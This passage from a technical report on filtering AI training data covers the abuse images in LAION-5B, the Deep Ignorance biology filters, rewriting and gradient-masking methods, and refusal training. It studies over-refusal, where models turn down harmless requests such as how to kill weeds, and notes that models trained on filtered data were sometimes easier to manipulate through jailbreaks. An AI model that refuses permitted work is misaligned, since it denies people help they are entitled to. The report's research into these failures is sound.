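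The estimate depends on the detectors making unrelated mistakes. If both react to the same technical vocabulary, they will tend to find the same documents and miss the same ones. If the overlap were 3,900 instead of 3,600, the estimated total would be 4,615, and the auditor would conclude that A had missed 115 documents when it had missed 500. Two classifiers trained on the same labels are a particularly poor choice because they are likely to share mistakes.

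### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-documented failure of this kind involves images. LAION-5B is a public list of about 5.8 billion links to web images, with their captions, which the non-profit LAION compiled from Common Crawl. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION had tried to remove child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with keywords, and a classifier had given each image a probability of being "not safe for work". In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known abuse images in the dataset.

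404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) reports that the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a website that hosted the dataset, had written that people had spent a lot of time looking for such material without finding any. Thiel told Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023) that his own search began with a sample of suspicious links from an outside party, none of which matched a known image.

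Thiel then combined several detectors, mainly PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. He also searched for images similar to confirmed ones and used a classifier that can recognise abuse images not already known. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such material, checked the results. The search found 3,226 suspected images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them.

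About one in every 5.8 million links led to a confirmed image of child abuse. A random sample would have needed about 17 million images for a 95% chance of including one, and in the United States even looking for such images is a crime. Blocking a list of sites would not have worked either, because Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* traces the images to many kinds of sources, including mainstream social media.

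Thiel told Hendrix that LAION's classifier had given most of these images a "not safe for work" probability above 90%. His search had started with highly rated images, which partly explains the figure, but LAION saw the same pattern when it later checked the whole dataset against lists of fingerprints. The main failure came after detection, when LAION left images with high ratings in the dataset and attached the rating as a tag, and the developers of the first Stable Diffusion models trained on a broad selection that included them. The classifier also had no separate category for abuse, so its ratings didn't distinguish these images from millions of legal pornographic ones. The keywords were supposed to do that, but some were legal terms that people who share such images don't use.

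### What the cleaned version removed

LAION withdrew the dataset as the findings came out. In a statement that day, LAION (2023) described its original filters as rigorous. Eight months later, LAION (2024) concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough to keep CSAM out of web-scale data, and published a cleaned version of the dataset, Re-LAION-5B.

To clean the dataset, LAION first compared it with more than 16 million fingerprints of images and links from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, as well as Thiel's own list. It removed all 2,236 matching links without anyone having to open them. Then it removed every image that had both a suspicious keyword and an unsafe score above 0.95, which came to about 65 million images. A stricter version, with a threshold of 0.45, removed about 176 million.

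LAION therefore removed about 29,000 other images for every link on the lists. Almost all of them were presumably legal, but the dataset shrank by only 1.1%. The over-filtering also solved a problem that Thiel had raised. Anyone can compare the old and new versions to see which links are gone, so deleting only the abuse images would have created a directory of them. The abuse images don't stand out among tens of millions of other deletions.

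LAION and Thiel disagree about how many such images the original dataset linked to. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found, partly because about 30% of the links he checked were already dead. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says that it refutes claims of many thousands. However, the bound covers only abuse images that an organisation had catalogued, and an exact fingerprint fails to match if someone has resized or otherwise changed the image.

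The Canadian list matched 1,129 links and Thiel's list 1,714. LAION's combined total implies that between 607 and 625 links were on both lists. From these figures, the two-detector formula gives a rough estimate of 3,100 to 3,200 links, about 900 more than LAION removed by fingerprint. The Canadian centre had helped to confirm Thiel's finds, so the lists were not independent and the estimate is probably too low, though some of the suspected images may have been legal. The second part of the cleaning should have caught many of the extra images, but not those with low scores, and Thiel had found 92 that scored below 0.95.

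Fingerprint lists make a good second detector because their mistakes are mostly unrelated to a classifier's. They rarely flag a harmless image, but they miss any harmful image that is new. A developer filtering weapons text could similarly list specific papers that experts consider dangerous, although the list could miss paraphrases and summaries, which are a bigger problem for text than for images.

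### Misses that last and alarms that cost

Missed material can stay in use for years. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training nudity detectors, contained nearly 680 known or suspected images of the abuse of minors. That is about one in 1,000, thousands of times the confirmed rate in LAION-5B. The collection had been available for download since June 2019. Of 50 academic projects the centre reviewed, 13 had used the collection and 29 had used a classifier trained on it.

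Correcting a dataset also does not change models already trained on it. Thiel praised the new version of LAION-5B but wanted developers to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The company Runway removed one older version of Stable Diffusion that week.

Amazon has chosen to accept many false positives when it scans training data for child sexual abuse material. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its "over-inclusive threshold" produces a high percentage of them. The US clearinghouse for reports of this material received more than a million related to AI in 2025, most of them from Amazon, compared with 67,000 the year before. Its staff could not act on Amazon's reports because the reports did not show where the images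 came from.

Amazon loses almost nothing by deleting a harmless image, but a false report takes up the time of people looking for abused children. A company can reasonably delete images at a low threshold and require a higher threshold or a human check before reporting them, as long as it still reports everything the law requires.

### Testing the model instead of the data

Training a test model, the last step in the audit for false exclusions, can also show that harmful content was missed, even when every detector missed it. This check gives more weight to documents the model learned from, but it can't identify them, and it only covers knowledge that someone has written a test for.

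Testing the model also suits some harms better than others. An abuse image harms the person in it whether or not a model learns from it. A model's output is also poor evidence of whether the dataset contained such images, because a generator can combine what it has learned from legal pornography and ordinary pictures of children. Hazardous instructions cause harm mainly through what the model learns, so testing the model comes closer to measuring that harm.

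*Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, is the fullest public example. It came out in August 2025 and appeared at ICLR in 2026. The team trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which had more scientific and instructional text. They wanted the models to lack biology knowledge that serves as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the training runs.

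The filter had two stages:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from papers that experts had marked as relevant to such weapons. The team kept a term only if those papers supplied at least 40% of its occurrences in their collection of biology papers. A document with at least two of the resulting 6,178 terms went on to the second stage.
2. An encoder scored these documents. Its training examples included expert-labelled papers, web pages labelled by a language model, and versions of the papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, because hazardous text on the web doesn't always look like a paper.

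Running both stages on the entire corpus added less than 1% to the compute used for training. The strict and lenient filters compared earlier are the paper's "strong" and "weak" filters. In keeping with the team's preference for over-filtering, the strong filter skipped the encoder and removed everything the term list flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase. The weak filter also relied on the term list alone in the main phase, but used both stages in the last phase.

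The term list's measured recall of 98% is less reliable than it looks, because most of the hazardous test documents were papers like those the list came from, or rewritten versions of such papers. The web pages in the test were ones the list had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them, and adding them automatically raised measured recall from 98.0% to 98.2%. The test therefore gives no information about hazardous web pages with fewer than two listed terms.

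The trained models provide better evidence. The next table covers all four filter combinations the team tested. In the multiple-choice test, the model is given four answers and picks one. In the completion test, the researchers check which answer the model assigns the highest probability of following the question, without showing it the answers side by side. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

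| Main phase | Last phase | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, completion | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List (strong filter) | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List (weak filter) | List and encoder | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and encoder | List and encoder | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List and encoder | List | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

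All four filtered models scored close to chance on the completion test. The choice of filter made little difference, which suggests that the documents the encoder returned to the corpus taught the models little about the forget domain, and that removing them as well was mostly over-filtering.

The weak filter's higher general score comes almost entirely from a seven-point gain on LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word. Scores on the other three general tests changed by less than half a point. Elsewhere the paper reports a LAMBADA score for the unfiltered model that is almost five points higher than the one used in this comparison, so most of the gain may be noise.

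The researchers had expected filtering to damage general ability more, and they wrote in a summary of *Deep Ignorance* that the result had moved them towards thinking that under-filtering is the more common concern. The evidence on general ability supports them, but *Deep Ignorance* warns that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't measure. Both groups of general-knowledge questions that it reports separately leave out virology and medical genetics, the subjects that filtering is most likely to harm.

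### What multiple-choice tests get wrong

The filtered models did better than chance when they could see the answer choices. They might have learned something from missed documents, or they might have been good at guessing. The questions came from WMDP, and always picking the longest answer gets 46% of its biology questions right. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw the answer choices without the questions.

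The team therefore set aside the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly. The table compares scores on these questions with scores on the other 868. (The paper's two sets of figures for the 868 differ by less than a percentage point.)

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
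| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

On the full test, the strong filter seems to have removed slightly more knowledge than the weak one. That advantage comes entirely from the guessable questions, and on the others the weak filter did slightly better. A developer who used the full test to choose between the filters would be judging them partly on how well each model guesses.

The 868 questions probably still contain some clues, since a question stayed in if even one of the three models failed to guess its answer. The completion test removes most clues but is also harder, so a model might know something and still fail. The truth is probably between the two results. The team ruled out one other explanation, that filtering had left the models unfamiliar with the question format, because extra practice with multiple-choice questions raised both the filtered and unfiltered models' scores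 by about two points.

A model could score low on either test and still have the knowledge, so *Deep Ignorance* also tested whether the filtered models would stay ignorant if trained further on the subject. After extensive further training, they improved but remained noticeably weaker than the unfiltered model, while a safeguard added after training failed quickly. But when the prompt supplied the relevant knowledge, the filtered models answered nearly as well as the unfiltered one, so a model that can search the web may not need to have learned a fact in training. The paper adds that someone with such a search tool could also use it without the model.

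### How much a few missed documents matter

For offensive speech, a few missed documents probably matter little, because a model can learn to be insulting from ordinary arguments. *Deep Ignorance* discusses two earlier studies in which models trained on data without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. It suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which require no special knowledge.

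For hazardous knowledge, the paper's figures suggest that a model of this size can tolerate some misses. With a threshold of 0.5, the two-stage filter removed 0.94% of the 410 million documents in the main phase, or about 3.9 million. If most of these were hazardous, and the term list caught 98% of all such documents, roughly 80,000 others got through. More got through if the list's recall was lower on web pages. Yet the model trained on data filtered with the list alone scored no better than chance on the completion test.

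This seems to conflict with the experiments on token filtering, where a small number of random labelling errors made a filter much less effective. A likely explanation is that the term list's misses weren't random. A document with fewer than two specialist terms probably contains little specialist detail, while random errors let through the most instructive passages as often as the least instructive ones. If so, a developer should judge a filter by which documents it misses as well as by how many.

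Larger models may learn more from the same missed documents, as Gu and colleagues' biography experiment suggests, since the critical share fell as models grew. Larger models also usually train on more text, and with the same base rate and recall, a corpus ten times as large contains ten times as many missed documents. Reflection's Beam has about 70 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance* and trained on more than 40 times as many tokens. *Deep Ignorance* tested only one model size and left the effect of size to future work.

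Other results appear to show the opposite. In Rathi and Radford's work on medicine and in the protein-model experiment, filtering reduced performance more in larger models than in smaller ones, relative to unfiltered models of the same size. But that gap can widen with model size even while the filtered models improve, as happened in the mutation test on viral proteins.

How dangerous a model is depends on what it can do, not on how much less it can do than an unfiltered version. To find out whether a filter will work in a large model, developers should therefore train filtered models of several sizes and track each model's own score on the forget domain. If those scores rise with size, the filter may be too weak for the full-sized model, even though the gap between filtered and unfiltered models keeps growing.

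## Rewriting, tagging or isolating flagged text instead of deleting it

Instead of deleting flagged text, a developer can rewrite it, tag it as harmful, or isolate what the model learns from it in a removable part of the network. Rewriting loses less when a harmless page is flagged by mistake, because the page stays in the corpus in some form. Isolation can limit the damage from harmful text that the filter misses.

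### Why deleting toxic text can backfire

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found early evidence that models may need some toxic text in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They scored C4 for toxicity with Perspective API, filtered it at several thresholds, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each filtered version. They measured how much toxic text each model produced, and how well it recognised toxic text in four test sets after being fine-tuned to do so. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

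| Filter | Share of corpus kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| C4's word list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Inverse filter (removes the least toxic text) | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output. The loss in recognition looks small overall, but most of it came from two sets of deliberately difficult examples. On the harder one, the score dropped from 84.2 to 75.6, while on an easier set it dropped only from 91.1 to 90.2. Less training data probably doesn't explain the loss, since a quality filter that kept just 46% of C4 improved recognition by 1.8%.

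Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output straight after pretraining, but developers normally suppress it afterwards. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic training data makes toxic output harder or easier to suppress. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models on each mixture.

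The team suppressed toxicity mainly by steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it generates text. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activity of each attention head (a component that combines information from different words) to tell toxic from harmless text. They then picked the 30 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted those heads' activity away from the direction associated with toxic text. The next table gives the toxicity of the models' output on one set of prompts, from 0 to 100, and their loss on ordinary web text (lower is better).

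| Method of suppression | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
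| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model without suppression, but less toxic under every method of suppression. The bottom row exaggerates this advantage, because strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's general ability more. A fairer comparison is between the weakly steered 4chan model and the strongly steered C4 model. The 4chan model was slightly less toxic (16.3 against 19.8) and much better at predicting ordinary text. Its advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, where with weak steering it was about as toxic as the C4 model with medium steering, though its loss was still lower.

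Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model stores concepts. It has more concepts than internal dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. If *v*ᵢ is the direction of concept *i*, with length 1, then

entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*.

A value of 0 means the concept's direction doesn't overlap with any other, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another concept's. In a toy model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. If a model rarely sees toxic text, its direction for toxicity may overlap with those for unrelated concepts, and steering against toxicity then also damages those concepts. The probes on Olmo-1B fit this account, but the effect was small. On average, they were about one percentage point more accurate in the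 model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained with none.

These results don't show that a developer should leave all abuse in the corpus. The smallest share of 4chan data tested was 5%, which adds a much larger amount of severe abuse than a web corpus normally contains, and with steering the benefit shrank once the share passed 10%. No experiment of this kind has shown that the amount of abuse normally found in a web corpus is enough to help. 4chan posts also differ from C4 in slang, subject and style, and any of these differences might have contributed to the benefit.

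### Rewriting and tagging

A model might be able to learn what abuse looks like without training on the abuse itself. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested this with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They built SafeLM, the 0-to-5 severity classifier that Minder and colleagues later used, and put flagged pages to use in four ways:

1. **Rewriting.** A language model turned pages with scores of 1 to 3 into text that explains the harm, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures.
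2. **Refusals.** It turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why.
3. **Moral education.** It turned those conversations into articles like the ones on educational websites.
4. **Tagging.** The team inserted a special marker at random points in harmful passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length. When the finished model writes, it considers several continuations at once, and at each step a search procedure drops the half that the marker is most likely to follow.

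All the models then received the same safety training, after which they rarely complied with harmful requests. The differences appeared when the team fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Such training is unrelated to safety, but it tends to weaken what a model learned in post-training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
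| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags and the search procedure | 8.4% |

The model trained only on the safest pages did worse than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model needs some exposure to harmful material to learn how to respond to it. But their filter was extremely strict, removing every page with a score of 1 or more. Minder and colleagues used a threshold of 3, and deleting only pages at or above that score might not have had the same effect.

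The paper credits moral education with the largest gain, but in its own figures that gain is the smallest of the three. Adding rewritten pages lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 10.2 percentage points compared with the score-0 model, adding refusals lowered it by 8.5, and adding moral education lowered it by 5.1. The order in which the team added them may also have affected these differences. Tagging worked better when the model saw the marker during pretraining. When the team introduced the marker only in post-training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

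Rewriting can remove facts and add details that weren't in the original. One page in the paper is a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It says that two of the Black victims are still hanging and a third is on the ground, and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a parent explains the picture to a child. The printed excerpt covers racism and the need for kindness but leaves out the year, the city and the number of victims. It also describes people hanging from trees, though the caption doesn't mention trees. A developer who rewrites millions of pages therefore needs to check a sample against the originals.

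*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method that rewrites text to remove toxicity while trying to stay closer to the original meaning. Models trained on the rewritten text were much less toxic and did about as well on other tasks, although the quality of their writing fell slightly.

Rewriting is much less suitable for hazardous instructions, because it is meant to change the framing and keep the information, and in a synthesis route the information itself is dangerous. A lecture on the dangers of nerve agents would still teach how to make them if it kept the synthesis steps.

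### When to add the rewritten text

Maini and colleagues used their rewritten and tagged data from the beginning of pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested later starts with the same kind of model and data. It compared four models, each trained on 600 billion tokens. One received the added data from the start, two received it after training on only safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of the run, and the fourth trained on only safe pages throughout.

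The best starting point depended on how the finished model generated its answers. With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest right after pretraining, and the one that saw only safe pages was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. With the search procedure that avoids the harm marker, starting immediately worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant, except against jailbreaks optimised for each model, where starting at 20% or 60% worked better.

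Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn about harm more deeply once it has learned basic language. Their design can't fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity, because a model that starts on the added data later also trains on less of it. But safety did not consistently rise or fall with the amount of added data, so timing probably has a separate effect.

This does not conflict with the finding that token filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training. In that experiment, the model had already learned medicine from unfiltered text, whereas the models with a late start here had trained only on safe text, so later training had nothing to undo.

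### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

For hazardous knowledge, a developer can let the model train on flagged text but control where in the network the knowledge ends up. Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking. A gradient is the signal that determines how much training changes each parameter. The method works as follows:

1. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the forget domain. In the bilingual experiment described earlier, this was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each block of the network.
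2. The developer sorts the corpus into text that is confidently flagged, text that is confidently harmless, and everything else, which stays unlabelled.
3. On flagged text, the whole network makes predictions, but the training program sets the gradients to zero outside the reserved part, so only that part learns.
4. On confidently harmless text, the program switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
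5. On unlabelled text, the whole network trains normally.
6. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which removes most of what they learned.

The advantage over deletion is in step 5, because the harmful text that the filter misses has less effect on the model. Shilov and colleagues treated Spanish as the forget domain and left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved part of the model, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. With deletion, the figure would be 100%, because a model trains normally on everything the filter misses.

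The proposed explanation is a process called absorption. Flagged Spanish text trains the reserved part of the model to handle Spanish. When the model later trains on an unlabelled Spanish story, that part already contributes most to predicting it, so most of the learning happens there. Measurements of the gradients supported this explanation, though the pattern was weaker in the rest of the network. The leakage also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

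In a second experiment, researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to keep it from learning biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier, which makes mistakes. They compared masking to both a weak filter, which deleted biology articles, and a strict one, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Among models that were equally good at other subjects, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model did.

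Masking was as hard to undo as strict filtering. Undoing either took about 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 85 million for weak filtering and 13 million for a standard unlearning method. Masking required about 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

The Spanish result is probably close to a best case, because every missed story resembled the flagged ones, so the reserved part could recognise it. Real detectors tend to miss documents that are unlike the flagged ones, like a laboratory protocol in slang or an attack written as bare source code. Such a document might not activate the reserved part, and the rest of the network would then learn from it. The Wikipedia experiment included some errors of this kind, but nobody has measured separately how well absorption works on them.

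### Giving some users access

A pretraining filter affects all users alike. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends gradient masking so that access can vary by user. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module of extra neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. A developer can leave the virology module on for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and switch it off for everyone else. With four modules, one training run produces 16 configurations, which would otherwise require 16 filtered models.

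The team trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Training on a virology text always updated the virology module, but updated the shared part of the network only half the time. During a fifth of the general training, the team switched on a randomly chosen module so that the shared part would work with or without one.

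Roland and colleagues compared models by what they call the compute ratio, the fraction of an unfiltered model's training after which it predicted a subject equally well. A lower ratio means better removal. With complete labels, removing a module worked about as well as filtering. When the team hid half the labels, the ratio on the forbidden subjects was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. GRAM was clearly better, but removal was still far from complete, since the model predicted these texts as well as the unfiltered one did 60% of the way through training.

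In a simpler method, the developer trains a model on filtered data and then adds an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each sensitive subject. This did equally well when the labels were complete, but no better than filtering when half of them were missing. The adapters also interfered with one another when several were on at once.

The team also trained models of up to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between them and unfiltered models of the same size grew with scale. In their summary of the work, Roland and colleagues add that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. They list non-random labelling errors and how to post-train a modular model as open problems.

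Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. Before releasing a model's weights openly, the developer would have to delete the modules, because anyone with the complete weights could switch them all on.

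### Training against the flagged text

*DETER*, the November 2026 study that used medicine as its forget domain, also trained the model to be bad at the subject. It first filtered out the documents most related to medicine, up to 20% of the corpus's tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it took one step in the opposite direction on some of the deleted documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. The next table shows how many million tokens of fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered one.

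| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, suppression made the filter about 20 times as hard to undo, with almost no effect on general text. It did somewhat more damage to biology than document filtering alone, but less than token filtering. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining, so someone with a modest collection of papers could still restore the knowledge. The advantage over token filtering also depended on the test, and after longer fine-tuning the two methods were about equal on medical questions.

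Wrongly flagging harmless text does more damage with this method than with ordinary filtering. If a filter deletes a harmless biology article, the model only fails to learn from it, but suppression trains the model against it. *DETER* therefore deletes the top 20% of the text but suppresses only documents from the top 5%, where the classifier's ranking is least likely to be wrong. The study did not vary the classifier's quality, so it is unknown how many such errors the method can tolerate.

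The way the optimiser is set up also shows why suppression needs testing under attack. An optimiser, the program that updates a model's parameters, keeps a running record of past gradients. When ordinary training and suppression shared one record, the model seemed to know far less about medicine than when each had its own, but almost all of that difference disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. The model trained with separate records was at least as hard to retrain. Sharing a record also severely damaged the model's knowledge of biology.

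### Does a model need examples of harm?

Filtering hazardous biology left models close to chance on the harder test in *Deep Ignorance*, while filtering toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and harder to steer away from it. One explanation for the difference is that a developer can withhold knowledge, but a model needs examples to judge what is toxic. A model is unlikely to work out the facts in a protocol for growing a virus on its own, whereas an insult is made of common words, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* points out.

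*Alignment Pretraining* also fits this explanation. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training data improved models' behaviour more than removing discussion of badly behaved ones did. The paper suggests adding good examples, putting discussions of bad behaviour in context, and deleting only especially harmful material.

However, part of the contrast comes from what researchers chose to measure. Researchers studying hazardous knowledge mostly test whether a model can still produce it. By that standard, filtering toxic text also worked, since it halved toxic output in the experiment by Longpre and colleagues. Researchers studying toxicity often test whether a model can recognise it. Filtering knowledge also weakens recognition, because the token-filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Filtering may have much the same effects in both cases,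 with the difference being what the developer needs from the model afterwards. A chatbot doesn't need to know any virology to refuse every question about enhancing viruses, but it does need to recognise toxicity, because it can't refuse every sentence that mentions an ethnic group.

The results from Maini and colleagues are also ambiguous, because their tests included requests for things like malware. A model trained only on safe pages may comply with such a request but be unable to write working malware. Its response still counts as a successful attack, although it would be of little use.

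A fair test would filter both kinds of text from the same corpus, with detectors of equal precision and recall, and measure the same outcomes for each. Those outcomes should include what the model produces, what it recognises, how easily post-training suppresses the harm, and how much fine-tuning brings it back. Researchers would need to test the natural share of toxic text as well as 0% and 10%, and repeat the experiment at several model sizes.

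The test should also separate judgement from subject matter, since every study so far has compared offensive speech with technical knowledge. Offensive speech includes some facts, such as the meaning of an obscure coded slur, and medicine requires some judgement, such as telling sound advice from reckless advice that uses the same terms. If the explanation is right, deleting every text that explains the slur should keep a model from using or recognising it, much as filtering does with a laboratory protocol. Deleting all the reckless advice should leave a model that knows plenty of medicine but is worse at spotting a dangerous recommendation. If filtering instead affects facts and judgement in the same way within each subject, the explanation is wrong, and developers should look for the cause in how common each kind of text is or how widely it is spread through the corpus.

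## Building refusal training sets that do not refuse too much

Chatbots learn what to refuse mainly from the example refusals and answers that developers use in post-training. If these examples are badly chosen or based on too broad a definition of harm, the model over-refuses, meaning it turns down harmless requests, such as a question about killing weeds.

### How refusals become attached to words

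*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model needs little safety data. The team took 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers, added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions with safe responses, most of them refusals, and fine-tuned three models on the mixtures. With 500 to 1,000 safety examples, the models' responses were far less harmful, and the models did about as well as before on general benchmarks. With 2,000, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was too cautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded harmful, such as where to shoot a photo. The team suspected that the training set had too few harmless examples of this kind.

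The 50 questions came from an early version of *XSTest* (2023), a set of 250 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones for contrast. The harmless ones include words with two meanings ("shoot a photo"), figures of speech ("kill time") and harmless targets ("kill weeds"). *XSTest* attributes false refusals to lexical overfitting, where models react too strongly to particular words. One version of Meta's Llama 2 dismissed a question about how to blow up a balloon as "not meaningful".

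A model can learn to refuse harmless requests because they contain a word that appears mostly in harmful training examples. Suppose a training set has 300 harmful requests, 60 of which contain "kill", and 10,000 ordinary requests, only two of which do. Refusal is correct for 60 of the 62 requests containing the word (97%), so a model can do well in training by refusing whenever "kill" appears. If the developer adds 60 boundary examples, such as how to kill weeds or a frozen computer program, each with a full answer, the share falls to 60 of 122 (49%). The word alone is then no longer enough to predict a refusal, and the model has to use the rest of the request.

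Boundary examples work only for the words and subjects they cover, so a developer needs them for every category of harm. HaloGuard's developers therefore used a written constitution to generate matched pairs of harmful and harmless examples. The harmful examples matter too, because a model that saw "kill" mostly in harmless questions could learn to ignore the word.

The wording of the refusals also matters. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, varying only the responses. The table shows the share of requests that two of the models answered. The harmless requests come from two benchmarks and resemble harmful ones. The harmful requests come from the benchmark on which the changes did more damage.

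| Response to harmful requests in training | Llama 3.1, harmless | Llama 3.1, harmful | Mistral, harmless | Mistral, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 40% | 2% | 52% | 0% |
| Reason only | 65% | 6% | 76% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 75% | 5% | 84% | 8% |

Dropping the stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") greatly reduced over-refusal, but the models also answered a few more harmful requests. On four tests that included jailbreaks, the models trained on reasons alone were about as safe as those trained on refusals with reasons.

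Much of the problem seems to come from repetition. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, Llama answered only 45% of the harmless look-alikes, even though the phrase has nothing to do with safety. When they used 15 different refusals instead of one stock refusal, it answered 55%. Developers who want explicit refusals should therefore at least vary them.

The evidence on individual words is less clear. In one experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to responses to requests containing "shoot", roughly 51 of the 256. The share of harmless "shoot" questions the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while its answer rates for "kill", "drug" and "steal" hardly changed. But when they did the same with "kill", the model answered only three fewer questions out of 50. The share of harmless questions about money it answered fell from 60% to 42% even when they attached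 the refusals to a different word.

### Two numbers to report together

A developer who measures only safety will miss over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that Llama Guard 3 labels a refusal of a harmless request "safe". That label is correct because the refusal contains nothing harmful, but it also means a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Suppose a developer tests three models on 200 harmful requests, 200 boundary requests (all harmless) and 600 ordinary ones.

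| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 180 | 120 | 196 |
| Boundary requests refused | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Ordinary requests refused | 0 | 10 | 4 |
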